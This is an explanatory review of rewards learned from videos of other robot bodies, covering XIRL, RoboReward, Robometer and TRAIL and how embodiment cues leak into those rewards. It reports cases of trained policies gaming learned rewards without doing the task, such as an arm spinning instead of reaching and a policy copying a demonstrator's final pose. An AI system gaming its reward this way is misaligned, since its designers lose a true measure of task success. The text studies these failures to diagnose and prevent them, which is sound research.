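# How rewards learned from other bodies respond to the robot instead of the task, and how policies exploit this

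## How a reward learned from other bodies trains a new robot

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a number called the reward scores what happened, and an algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later attempts score higher. The rule that turns a situation into an action is the policy. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOREWARD*, state the aim as finding the policy π with the largest value of

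V^π = E^π[ Σ γ^t r_t ],

where E^π is the average over what happens when the robot follows π, r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula contains no description of the task. Whatever the designer wants from the robot has to enter through r.

In a simulated sweeping task, a robot moves on a flat square surface, viewed from above, and has to push three blocks of debris into a pink zone at the top. The reward is easy to write because the simulator tracks every block's position, so it can be the fraction of blocks in the zone. In a real kitchen there are only camera images, so someone must score each attempt by hand or build and tune a formula for each task. Lee and colleagues blame the lack of accurate rewards for how little reinforcement learning has spread in real-world robotics. The alternative is to learn the reward from videos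 of the task. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, since it starts from good behaviour and works back to a reward that would explain it.

The videos can show a different body from that of the robot being trained. An embodiment is the body that acts, including its shape, gripper, joints and way of moving and, in practice, the cameras on or around it. The bodies in the videos, human or robot, are the source embodiments. The target robot later trains on the reward, and its body is not among the sources. A transferred reward is one learned from source embodiments and used to train a target robot.

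Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, give two reasons to transfer a reward instead of the movements themselves. Videos usually don't record the demonstrator's motor commands, and one body's commands may be meaningless for another. A reward should avoid both problems, because it describes the task and leaves the robot to work out how to do it. They also cite earlier work which found that learned rewards are often entangled with the dynamics of the body that gave the demonstrations.

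### Four forms of visual reward

A visual reward is a neural network that takes in images and puts out a number. Four designs are common.

The first measures the distance to a goal image, which shows the finished task. An encoder turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and is trained so that images from similar stages of the task have embeddings that are close together. The reward is the negative distance between the embeddings of the current image and the goal image, so it rises towards zero as the scene comes to resemble the goal.

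A progress reward estimates how far the task has advanced, usually from 0 to 1. The easiest way to label training data is by elapsed time, so frame 30 of a successful 60-frame video gets the label 0.5. In their survey of progress reward models, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider progress harder to judge than success. The same image can represent different stages of different tasks, and the correct estimate may depend on events that the current image no longer shows.

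A success detector only classifies whether the task is complete. One simple way to build one is to train a classifier with the last frame of every demonstration as a positive example and earlier frames as negatives, then use its predicted probability as the reward. Engineers often use the detector to end the episode as well. A yes-or-no signal can be a poor training signal when it is the only reward. When Lee and colleagues trained policies on three simulated manipulation tasks, learned progress rewards worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, but a learned success reward did much worse.

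The discriminator is a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and it needs no picture of the goal. The learner's reward goes up when its behaviour is likely to pass as the expert's. In *Learn what matters* (Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques, 2022), the classifier compares transitions, which are pairs of successive states. It keeps training alongside the policy, so the reward changes as the robot improves. Because the expert and learner have different bodies, the method first reduces the expert's state to the components that matter for the task. In the sweeping task, the components that gave the blocks' positions were clearly separate from those that gave the robot's.

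### XIRL, step by step

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) set the pattern for transferred rewards. It used the goal-distance form and trained the encoder on videos of several bodies doing the same task. The training needs no labels, not even for which body appears in each video.

Its training signal is temporal cycle-consistency, which amounts to a round trip between two videos. Suppose video i shows a long stick sweeping the blocks and video j shows a gripper doing so. The procedure picks a frame t from the first video, say frame 20, and compares its embedding V_i^t with the embedding of every frame k in the second. Each frame of the second video gets a weight

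α_k = exp(−‖V_i^t − V_j^k‖²) / Σ_k exp(−‖V_i^t − V_j^k‖²),

so that close matches count for most. The weighted average of the second video's embeddings is the "soft nearest neighbour" of frame 20. The procedure then runs the same comparison in the other direction, from this average back to all the frames of the first video, and computes the frame number μ on which the trip is expected to land. The loss is (μ − t)². A return to frame 20 costs nothing. A return to frame 35 costs 225, and the training algorithm adjusts the encoder to shrink that figure over many frames and many pairs of videos.

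The loss is small only if the embedding captures something that both videos share and that changes in a regular order. The pink zone doesn't qualify because it looks the same in frame 20 and frame 35, and the outline of the long stick doesn't because the videos don't share it. The number of blocks already in the zone meets both conditions, so the embedding ends up tracking progress. But the loss isn't specific to blocks, and the robot's own position might work nearly as well in this task, since every episode starts with the robot below the debris and the debris has to go to the top.

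With the encoder trained, Zakka and colleagues take the last frame of every demonstration, from all source embodiments, and average the embeddings:

g = (1/N) Σ φ(last frame of video i),

where φ is the encoder and N the number of videos. This goal embedding g stands for "finished". The reward for a state s is then

r(s) = −(1/κ)‖φ(s) − g‖²,

with φ(s) the embedding of the current image. The constant κ is the average distance between the first frames and the goal, and it keeps the reward in a range that suits the learning algorithm. The reward is never positive, and it reaches zero only where the current embedding coincides with g. It also gives the robot a score at every step, whereas the count of blocks in the zone stays flat until a block crosses the line.

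The encoder stays frozen while the target robot trains on r with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the sweeping experiments, the policy receives coordinates instead of images: the robot's position and angle, the position of each block, and the distances between them. Only the reward is computed from images, so these experiments test the reward without also testing whether the policy can find the blocks in an image.

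### The X-MAGICAL test

Zakka and colleagues built the sweeping task into a benchmark, X-MAGICAL, with four bodies. Three are sticks that differ only in length (short, medium and long). The fourth, the gripper, is round and has two arms that open and close. The long stick can sweep all the debris at once, while the short stick and the gripper often have to take one block at a time, so their demonstrations run longer. Each body has 1,000 demonstrations, all from policies trained on the true reward. Zakka and colleagues threw out every attempt that might have failed.

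XIRL tested transfer by holding out one body at a time, training the encoder on the other three, and using the resulting reward to train the held-out body. It repeated each run with five random seeds and scored policies over 50 episodes. The held-out bodies learned to sweep. The XIRL reward beat the other learned rewards in the comparison, including a success classifier, and the robots learned from it at least as fast as from the simulator's own reward. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

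Other groups have since repeated the central finding. Mattson and colleagues held out the medium stick and trained the reward on successful videos of the other three bodies. The resulting policy consistently pushed in all three blocks. This is a fairly easy test, because the medium stick's length falls between those of two source bodies. The gripper is a harder case, because all of its sources are sticks. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues tested all four bodies in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* (2022) and found that XIRL performed about as well as their own method, which applies the same reward formula to the outlines of detected objects instead of whole images.

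That parity depended on the scene looking the same in the videos and in training. When Kumar and colleagues varied the colour, shape and size of the blocks for the target robot, XIRL's success rate was 0.35 with the gripper and 0.56 with the long stick, compared with 0.58 and 0.99 for the object-based reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues also report that XIRL did poorly on this benchmark, but they learned the reward from a single source body and applied the formula to coordinates instead of images, so their result is little evidence of how well the original method works.

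The evidence for transfer from people to robots is weaker. Zakka and colleagues trained a reward on real videos of people pushing an object and used it to teach a simulated Sawyer arm, which learned faster than it did from the environment's reward alone. According to Kumar and colleagues, though, that experiment also used the environment's success signal. When they removed that signal and moved the goal between episodes, Zakka and colleagues' method, XIRL, succeeded 12.5% of the time, against 61% for a reward written by hand for the task. Zakka and colleagues did not train a policy on a physical robot.

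### Scoring states that no demonstrator visited

The XIRL reward is learned only from videos that end in success, but it must also score the failures of a robot that is still learning. In X-MAGICAL, the robot takes 5,000 random steps before its policy chooses any actions, and for a long while afterwards it will miss blocks, push them the wrong way or leave them behind. Zakka and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the encoder to generalise to states outside the demonstrations. They show it doing so in a few recorded failures, where the learned reward broadly followed the true one, though an arm that ran into a drawer without opening it still collected partial reward.

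Adding failed videos to the training set makes XIRL perform worse. Mattson and colleagues trained it on a mixture of good and bad attempts and supplied correct goal images for the final step. The resulting policy could not bring a single block close to the zone. Cycle-consistency relies on all the videos passing through the same stages, so it tends to align the end of a failed attempt with the end of a successful one. As a result, the learned reward spiked at the end of a failed run.

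Testing the reward on recorded videos also didn't reveal the collapse. The broken reward ordered 75% of pairs of held-out attempts correctly. A variant that aligned videos only with others of similar quality ordered 71% correctly, but it trained a far better policy. A reward can rank most recordings correctly and still be wrong in the part of the task where the policy spends its time.

### General reward models

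XIRL needs a new encoder for each task. Recent work aims to build one reward model for many tasks and robots, usually starting from a vision-language model, a large network that takes images and text as input and has already been trained on internet data. The goal is then specified by a sentence, such as "pull the drawer out", instead of XIRL's average of final frames.

RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues, takes a task description and the video of a whole episode, and returns a single score only at the end, from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Its 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions were fine-tuned from the open model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 scored episodes. Most of the footage is from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations on 22 robot bodies. The rest is from RoboArena, where people had scored the successes and failures of policies on a single type of robot.

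Since the larger collection contains only successes, Lee and colleagues created failures from it. They kept a video and changed the instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short and scored them as partial progress. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error on their benchmark rose from 0.845 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. The larger model had the lowest error of the 22 they compared, at 0.665. When it supplied the reward for training a real WidowX arm, success rose from 5% to 50% on moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% on opening a drawer. With rewards from a human judge, success reached 75% and 90%.

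Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate reward models produced better policies in simulation, with a correlation of 0.83. This seems to conflict with Mattson's result. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues compared versions of one model at different stages of training, while Mattson and colleagues compared methods that go wrong in different ways.

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), presented in July, describes a model that gives feedback during the episode. From an instruction and a video, the model estimates progress from 0 to 1 and predicts success for every frame. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better. Its training set, RBM-1M, holds over a million trajectories from 21 robot bodies, along with videos of people, and deliberately includes failures. In successful demonstrations, frame t of T gets the clock label t/T.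 Failed attempts have no such label, because nobody can say how far along they were at each moment, so the model only has to rank them below a success at the same task. Other examples pair a video with the wrong instruction, or play part of a video backwards to imitate a robot undoing its own work.

Liang and colleagues want failed attempts in the training data for the same reason that XIRL's history suggests. A reward model in use constantly scores attempts unlike its training data, many of them produced by the exploration of the policy it is training. In their online experiment, a robot arm started with a 20% success rate at putting a bowl on a table. After 10,000 steps, it reached 85% with Robometer's rewards and 55% with rewards from the smaller RoboReward.

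RBM-1M includes recordings from the same robot platform, so success with that arm is not evidence of transfer to a new body. With training sets this broad, the target robot is often among the sources. Liang and colleagues also used an SO-101 arm, which RBM-1M does not contain. On the SO-101, Robometer's rewards gave on average 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative over two tasks. But that policy learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, so it could not try new behaviour and see how the reward scored it.

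## What leakage and exploitation are, and how they differ

A reward learned from videos should depend on the task state, the facts that determine whether the task is done. In the sweeping task, these are the positions of the blocks. The videos also contain embodiment cues, features that depend on the body or its camera and can change while the task state stays the same. Examples are the gripper's colour, the angle of the arm, the speed of the motion and the position of the camera.

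Leakage is a change in the reward caused by an embodiment cue while the task state stays fixed. If r(s, c) is the reward for task state s and cue c, the cue leaks when

r(s, c′) ≠ r(s, c)

for some other value c′ that the cue could take. The definition describes an experiment. Someone leaves the blocks where they are, swaps the short stick for the long one and scores the new image. If the score moves, the stick's length leaks into the reward. Scoring a video of one robot against a video of another is a weaker test, because the blocks, the timing and the camera probably differ too.

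The camera is the easiest cue to change this way, since several cameras can film the same moment. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, measured how far a reward model's predictions for the same state varied between cameras, using the standard deviation across cameras averaged over time and trajectories. For a version of Robometer fine-tuned to judge a simulated cube-picking task, this average was between 0.041 and 0.057 on a progress scale from 0 to 1, depending on the group of cameras. This is a direct measure of leakage, but Tu and colleagues did not train a policy with the reward, so they did not measure how the leakage affects a robot.

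The experiment also requires deciding what belongs to the task state. If the task is to lift a cup, the task state includes whether the gripper is holding the cup but not the gripper's colour. An arm that has moved close to the cup without touching it is a harder case. The cup hasn't moved, so extra reward for the approach counts as leakage, even though it may help a robot that goes on to lift the cup.

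"Leakage" has another use in this field. In an experiment without rewards, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SCAR*, apply motion from one robot's videos to an image of a different robot, and a network predicts the frames that follow. They call it "embodiment leakage" when the first robot's appearance shows up in those frames.

### When leakage becomes exploitation

Exploitation is training that raises the reward through a leaked cue without a matching rise in task success. Leakage is a property of the reward and can exist before anyone trains a robot with it, whereas exploitation happens during training. Demonstrating exploitation requires showing that the reward rose without a matching rise in success and that changing the cue accounts for the difference, since the extra reward could otherwise come from some other mistake.

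An invented reward makes the difference concrete. It scores each episode once, at the end:

reward = 0.6 × task done + 0.4 × likeness to the demonstrator's final pose.

"Task done" is 0 or 1, and likeness runs from 0 to 1. The last column subtracts 0.3 from every score, as might happen if the robot had a gripper unlike any in the training videos.

| Attempt | Task done | Likeness | Score | Score with unfamiliar gripper |
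|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays idle | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | −0.26 |
| Robot copies the final pose only | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Robot succeeds in a new pose | 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The idle robot and the mimic leave the task in the same state, so the extra 0.32 that the mimic scores is leakage. It would be exploitation if training turned an idle robot into a mimic, because its reward would become nine times as large while its success rate stayed at zero.

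The reward still ranks these attempts correctly, because no failure can score above 0.4 and no success can score below 0.6. A test on recorded videos would therefore show no ranking errors. But an algorithm that averages over many attempts can still favor reliable mimicry over rare success.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal account of the general problem. Let J₁ be a policy's average return under the true reward and J₂ its average return under the proxy, which is the reward used in its place. The two rewards are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

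J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The true reward is then higher for π′ and the proxy is higher for π. The rewards count as hackable even if nobody has trained either policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every stochastic policy is available, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same value. Almost any learned reward is therefore hackable in this sense, but this doesn't establish that a particular robot will exploit it.

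*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy chosen as the starting point. This definition suits a system that already works reasonably well. It would miss the robot in the example if the base policy were the idle one, because the idle policy's success is already zero and can't fall further.

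### Other failures that look similar

In a signal-limited failure, the robot doesn't learn because its reward is too flat or noisy, and it gains no false reward. Neither reward nor success rises much, whereas in exploitation the reward rises but success doesn't. The remedy for a signal-limited failure is a more informative reward, but strengthening an exploited reward could reinforce the wrong behaviour.

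False rewards can be worse than missing ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compares an agent that gets no instruction-following reward with agents trained using simulated reward models that sometimes reward instructions the agent hasn't carried out. The false rewards slowed learning so much that the agent without the extra reward did better. When the simulated reward also ignored the order of the instructions, the agent got stuck repeating a cycle of useless actions. These failures occurred without a change of body, so they are evidence about false positives in general.

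A false positive is a high reward or success verdict given to a failed execution. Leakage is only one possible cause. If a reward model gives a robot a high reward for lifting the wrong cup, the mistake concerns the object and would probably remain with a different gripper.

The colour and shape of the unfamiliar gripper in the table are fixed cues, which the policy can't change, while the final pose is a controllable cue, which the policy can change by acting. Subtracting 0.3 from every episode's score meets the definition of leakage, but it preserves the order of the scores and the gaps between them. When the score at the end is the only reward, this doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does multiplying every score by the same positive number. Skalse and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they order the policies in the same way.

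The change becomes harmful when a success detector compares the score with a fixed threshold, such as 0.6. The detector would accept the successful attempt at its original score of 0.68 but miss it when the change lowers the score to 0.38. If the detector supplies the reward, the robot now gets none even when it succeeds, so a fixed cue has caused a signal-limited failure. If the detector ends the episode, the robot keeps moving after it has finished and may undo its own work. An offset in the other direction would be worse, because adding 0.3 would raise the mimic's score to 0.66 and the detector would accept a failure.

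*VLAW* (2026) uses a threshold of this kind. It reports that a vision-language model gave too many false positives when asked directly whether a robot had succeeded, so *VLAW* counts an attempt as a success only when the model's probability for "yes" is above 0.8. This greatly reduced false positives in a comparison with human labels on 40 attempts. But with a stricter threshold, a smaller offset is enough to push a real success below it, so a threshold chosen on one robot may not suit another.

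### A constant paid at every step

An offset can also change what the robot learns when the reward arrives at every step instead of once at the end. A constant b added to each step changes the return of an episode of T steps by

b(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)),

which is about bT when γ is close to 1. If all episodes have the same length, they all gain or lose the same amount. If their lengths differ, the constant becomes a payment for time.

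Suppose an episode ends when the robot succeeds or after 50 steps, and success takes 20 steps. If the reward subtracts 0.3 per step, a robot that succeeds loses 6 points and one that fails loses 15, which adds to the incentive to finish. If the reward adds 0.3 per step, the robot that fails gets 9 points more than the one that succeeds, and a bonus of 0.6 for doing the task is too small to offset that.

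*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for reward learning, isolates this effect in a task where the agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a third state that ends the episode. In one version every step gives a reward of +1, so the agent should keep moving. In the other every step gives −1, so it should end the episode. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards short or long episodes will do well on one version and badly on the other.

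The same thing happens with learned rewards. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compares ways of turning a discriminator's output into a reward. When the reward was always positive, the agents failed to learn the task and every episode ran to the time limit. Always-negative rewards worked better when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways, the agents ended episodes sooner but succeeded less often. XIRL's reward is never positive, so it would also favour ending episodes early if the robot could do so. This effect would be stronger for a body whose embeddings lie far from the goal.

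Even a progress reward with no offset can favour waiting over finishing. Staying at 0.9 progress for 50 steps gives a total reward of 45, while finishing in 20 steps gives at most 20 if the episode then ends. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen et al., 2025) uses the term "semantic trap" for cases where a detailed reward changes which policy is best and draws the robot towards intermediate rewards. That can happen without any embodiment cue, so it isn't necessarily leakage.

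One repair changes how the algorithm treats the end of an episode. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains how a method called Discriminator-Actor-Critic does this. Many algorithms implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends, which encourages the agent to end episodes early if the reward at every step is negative and to prolong them if it is positive. Discriminator-Actor-Critic adds an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves, and learns a reward for it, so ending early no longer has an automatic value of zero.

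Another repair pays for improvement instead of the current level. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, first compute an error e for how far the observed motion departs from what their model expects. They turn it into a score φ = exp(−e), and the reward is the change in that score:

r_t = φ_t − φ_(t−Δt).

If an unfamiliar gripper lowered every φ by the same amount, subtracting one φ from another would cancel the change. If the gripper instead added a constant b to every e, it would multiply the reward by exp(−b), which only rescales it. But Li and colleagues then standardise the reward by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and subtracting the mean can reintroduce a small constant reward at every step.

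### Information that is present but unused

A common way to look for embodiment cues is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on a network's internal representation. If the probe can identify the robot, the representation contains information about the body. The method's main limitation, according to Belinkov (2021) in *Probing Classifiers*, is that the probe is separate from the original model, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information.

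The goal-distance reward shows how the two can come apart. Suppose an encoder describes each image with two numbers, p for progress and b for the body. Two source bodies have b = −1 and b = +1, with equal numbers of videos, so the average goal lies at p = 1 and b = 0. With κ set to 1, the reward is

r = −(p − 1)² − b².

A probe can identify the body every time from the sign of b, yet the reward gives both bodies the same score at every stage because b² is 1 for both. A new gripper with b = 3 would score 8 points lower than either of them at the same stage. The probe's perfect accuracy on the source bodies would not have revealed that their scores are equal or what the new gripper would score.

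Testing whether a model uses a property requires changing the representation. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's representation and checks whether the model's predictions change. It found that a property can be easy to decode without being important to the prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the method depends on removing the chosen property without damaging anything else. It also describes activation patching, which takes the part of one input's representation that the probe reads and copies it into another input's representation. In a reward model, this would mean copying the "body" part of one robot's embedding into another's while keeping the task state the same. If the reward changed, the model would be using that part.

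*Improving Cross-embodiment Transfer in Latent Action Models with Action-Similarity Supervision* (Alvarez, Caballero and colleagues, 2026) is a hard case, though its experiment concerns actions, not rewards. A latent action is a short code that a network infers from two images to describe what changed between them. The researchers trained several latent action models on simulated videos of two robots, Aloha and Franka, each of which demonstrated three tasks. A policy learned to produce the codes, and a separate decoder turned them into commands for each robot. The researchers then tested whether each robot could do the tasks that only the other had demonstrated.

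A probe identified the robot with 100% accuracy from every latent action space tested, where guessing would give 50%. Yet transfer success ranged from 15.3% to 63.3% across the models compared, so the probe's accuracy couldn't explain why some models transferred better than others.

The probe may not have been detecting the robot. Only one robot demonstrated each task, so a probe that recognised the task could also identify the robot. When Alvarez and colleagues tried the probe on the recorded movements of the robots' hands, a description that both robots share, it still reached 77.9%. Differences in the tasks or in speed could have been enough to tell the robots apart. In a cleaner test, both robots would perform the same tasks, and researchers would then remove the body information from the codes to see whether transfer changes.

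The study also found that the codes contained usable information for a third robot, the UR5. A new decoder could recover commands from the codes, and replaying those commands completed three of six attempts at two simple tasks. But the frozen policy failed all 300 episodes when it had to control the UR5 itself.

A failed probe doesn't settle the matter either. Liu and colleagues train their encoder to defeat a classifier that tries to identify the robot. For the best possible classifier, the loss is

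H(e) − I(e; z),

where H(e) is the uncertainty about which robot it is and I(e; z) is how much the code z reveals about it. Raising this loss removes information about the robot. As they point out, a code that is the same for every input would also reveal nothing, so they need a second loss to keep it useful. The equivalent in a reward model is one that gives every image 0.5. Such a reward has no leakage and can't be hacked, but a robot can't learn anything from it.

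### How leakage leads to exploitation

Li and colleagues argue that errors in a reward's representation become targets for optimisation. For a leaked embodiment cue, the argument has four premises:

1. The cue accompanied success in the training videos.
2. The training loss did not penalise using it.
3. The target robot can change the cue without doing the task.
4. Optimisation finds that route before or alongside the task.

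Some of the clearest evidence that a cue can become tied to success comes from rewards learned for a single robot. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards on comparisons between pairs of simulated attempts. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Most attempts approached from the front, so the reward model learned to favour a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth. That distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so a robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

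The first premise fails if the videos show the cue and success each occurring without the other. A fixed cue, such as the gripper's colour, can't track progress within a video because it never changes. It can still become associated with success if different robots supply the good and bad attempts. RoboReward's training data had some of this risk because all the real failures came from a single type of robot, but the artificial failures weakened the link between that robot type and failure.

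Good results on held-out data don't show that the loss has penalised the cue. Tien and colleagues found that their learned rewards ordered between 92.8% and 97.6% of test pairs correctly in three tasks. The test pairs came from the same kind of data as the training pairs, so the cue worked equally well on both. When they used one of these rewards to train a robot arm to reach a target, the arm spun instead and succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The learned reward gave the spinning policy 45.0 points and the successful one 3.4, so the failure came from the reward and not from poor optimisation.

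The second premise fails if the loss penalizes use of the cue, for instance when the training data include failed attempts that end in the demonstrator's pose and have low scores. Removing information about the robot's identity, as Liu and colleagues do, is less certain to work. If every source robot pulls back its arm after finishing, the movement doesn't reveal which robot it is. A classifier that detects only identity therefore doesn't push the encoder to discard the movement, and the reward can still use it as a sign of success.

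The task and the robot's body determine whether the robot can produce the cue by itself. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built a simple grid world in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. In attempts that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, but the agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere. In a version with moving obstacles, the training data may include stops away from the goal, from which the reward model could learn that calm water isn't enough.

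The third premise fails for a cue such as the gripper's colour, though the robot may still control how much of the gripper the camera sees. It also fails if the robot's joints can't reach the demonstrator's pose, or if the robot can reach that pose only by completing the task. So the same reward might be safe with a stiff arm but exploitable with a more flexible one. This fits Skalse and colleagues' definition, in which hackability depends on which policies are available.

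Training won't necessarily find such a route. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier work by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built imperfect rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In the toy example, a robot that already succeeds often may learn to do the task more reliably before it discovers that the pose increases its reward. It may then learn the pose too and finish in a position that is awkward for its body, raising its score from 0.68 to as much as 1. That extra reward would come from the leaked cue, but it would do little harm if the robot kept completing the task.

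The four premises describe only one route to exploitation. Tan and colleagues warn that a robot will explore situations missing from the training videos, where a reward model may give unjustified high scores. The cue that triggers such a score need not have accompanied success in the videos. Their optional safeguard estimates progress once from the starting image and once from the goal image. When the two disagree, the method gives them little weight and stays close to its previous estimate. This can block some false rewards, but both estimates come from the same model, so a cue that raises them equally would pass the check.

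## The look of the gripper and the robot

A robot can't repaint its own gripper, so the gripper's colour is a fixed cue, and an experimenter can change it without altering the arm, the camera or the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) did this with a simulated Sawyer arm that had to lift a block. People had steered the arm through 100 demonstrations. The researchers made the gripper dark in the demonstrations and light for the learner, to imitate the scratches and wear that change a real robot's appearance after data collection.

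The reward came from a discriminator, and the baseline was a version of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), the standard method of this kind. When the grippers matched, the baseline scored about 165 out of 200 within 12 hours of training. With the dark gripper in the demonstrations, it got worse at lifting the block. Randomly varying the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images didn't prevent the decline. TRAIL, the paper's own method, still solved the task and did better than the human demonstrators.

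This is the cleanest evidence that a gripper's look can affect a learned reward, because colour was the only thing the researchers set out to change. But the test is narrow, because both grippers had the same shape and moved the same way, and the discriminator kept training alongside the policy, whereas a reward like XIRL's is frozen before the target robot starts. The paper shows the decline only as learning curves, so its exact size is unclear.

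### Why the discriminator relies on colour

GAIL's reward is R = −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an image shows the expert. If z is the log-odds of that probability, so that D = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the reward becomes

R = log(1 + e^z).

Suppose a lifted block adds 2 to z and a block on the table subtracts 2. Lifting the block then raises the reward from 0.13 to 2.13. If the light gripper subtracts another 4 from z, lifting the block raises the reward only from 0.002 to 0.13. Lifting still earns more reward, but the gap has shrunk from 2.00 to 0.12, and the learning algorithm has to detect it despite any noise in the reward.

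The problem gets worse during training, because the reward becomes less informative just as the robot starts to succeed. At first the robot leaves the block on the table, so both the block's position and the gripper's colour separate its images from the expert's. As the robot improves, lifted blocks appear in both sets of images, and the block's position becomes less useful for telling them apart. The gripper's colour still separates the two sets perfectly, so the discriminator gives it more weight.

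Żołna and colleagues contrast this with image generation, where the same kind of contest between two networks works well. An image generator controls every pixel, so it could darken the gripper, but a robot controls only its own movements.

Keeping successes out of the learner's data is a partial remedy. The researchers stop an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above that episode's median for 10 steps in a row. A lifted block then remains a sign of the expert, because the learner's images rarely show one. The baseline in the colour test already used a simpler version, which stopped every episode after 100 steps, and still got worse. Stopping early can't help much with a cue that is visible from the first frame.

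The researchers also tested the extreme case, in which the discriminator recognises the expert perfectly from an irrelevant feature. They gave every expert image a reward of 1 and every learner image a reward of 0, so the robot got no reward whatever it did. On the lifting task, robots trained this way still reached about half of TRAIL's final score, probably because the algorithm kept the human demonstrations in its memory and learned from the rewards attached to them. When the researchers put two extra blocks on the table, the average score fell below 5 out of 200. A policy's moderate success is therefore weak evidence that its reward was informative.

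The extra blocks also hurt the ordinary baseline, whose best score was about 30, compared with about 180 for TRAIL. Its discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, and it classified 25 new demonstrations as the learner's. When the researchers started the learner's episodes from the memorised positions, the baseline did much better. They thus confirmed the mechanism by changing the suspected cue and observing the effect on the policy, although the cue in this case was not one of embodiment.

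### Constraining sets

TRAIL trains the discriminator to ignore features that identify the expert even when no task behaviour is visible. The designer chooses two "constraining sets", one of expert images and one of learner images, that differ only in features irrelevant to the task. By default, the sets contain the first 10 frames of every episode, before the arm has made any progress on the task. In the colour test, the gripper is dark in one set and light in the other.

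The discriminator then maximises

L = G(expert, learner) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(early expert, early learner),

where G is GAIL's usual objective, the sum of log D over expert images and log(1 − D) over learner images. The first term rewards the discriminator for separating the expert from the learner. The second term penalises it for doing so on the early frames, but only while its accuracy there is at least 50%. Without that condition, the discriminator could increase L by labelling the dark gripper as the learner's, which would still be using colour.

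The method worked well with anything from 1 to 20 early frames on the two tasks in which the researchers varied the number. Performance declined gradually beyond that, presumably because later frames contain task behaviour that the discriminator needs. Images of a robot moving at random worked about as well as early frames. In the hardest version of the lifting task, which combined the dark gripper with the extra blocks, the method eventually outperformed direct imitation of the demonstrations with either kind of constraining set, while GAIL never started to improve.

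Early frames help with a cue like the gripper's colour, which is visible from the start, but they wouldn't help with one that appears only later, such as the demonstrator's final pose. The method needs images of the learner while the discriminator is still training. For a reward frozen in advance, a designer could in principle collect a few images of the idle target robot, but Żołna and colleagues didn't test this. All of their experiments were in simulation.

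### A reward learned on one arm and used on another

Replacing the whole robot is a more realistic test, but it's harder to interpret. The swap changes the robot's appearance, its poses and often the camera. If the reward gets worse, you can't tell from the experiment which of these changes was responsible.

*What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) learned a reward from videos of a simulated Franka arm and used it to train a simulated Kuka arm. The robot had to push two objects into a goal region together instead of one at a time. The method, RAPL, starts from an image encoder pretrained on general photographs. A simulated person ranks videos in groups of three, and the encoder learns to give similar embeddings to videos the person considers similar. RAPL needed 150 of these rankings.

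The reward compares the robot's attempt with a demonstration:

r_t = −Σ c(φ(o_t), φ(o⁺_k)) μ_(t,k),

where the sum runs over the frames k of the demonstration. Here φ is the encoder, o_t is the robot's current image, o⁺_k is frame k of the demonstration, and c is the distance between the two embeddings. The weights μ describe the cheapest way of matching all the frames of one video to all the frames of the other, which mathematicians call optimal transport.

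The Kuka's attempts were compared with videos of a Franka, so any difference between the arms that remains in the embeddings directly affects the reward. Suppose this difference adds the same amount δ to every distance. The matching with the lowest total distance doesn't change, and each reward in a video of T frames falls by δ/T, so the total reward falls by δ. If all episodes have the same length, the best policy stays the same. A difference that varied with the arm's pose wouldn't cancel in this way.

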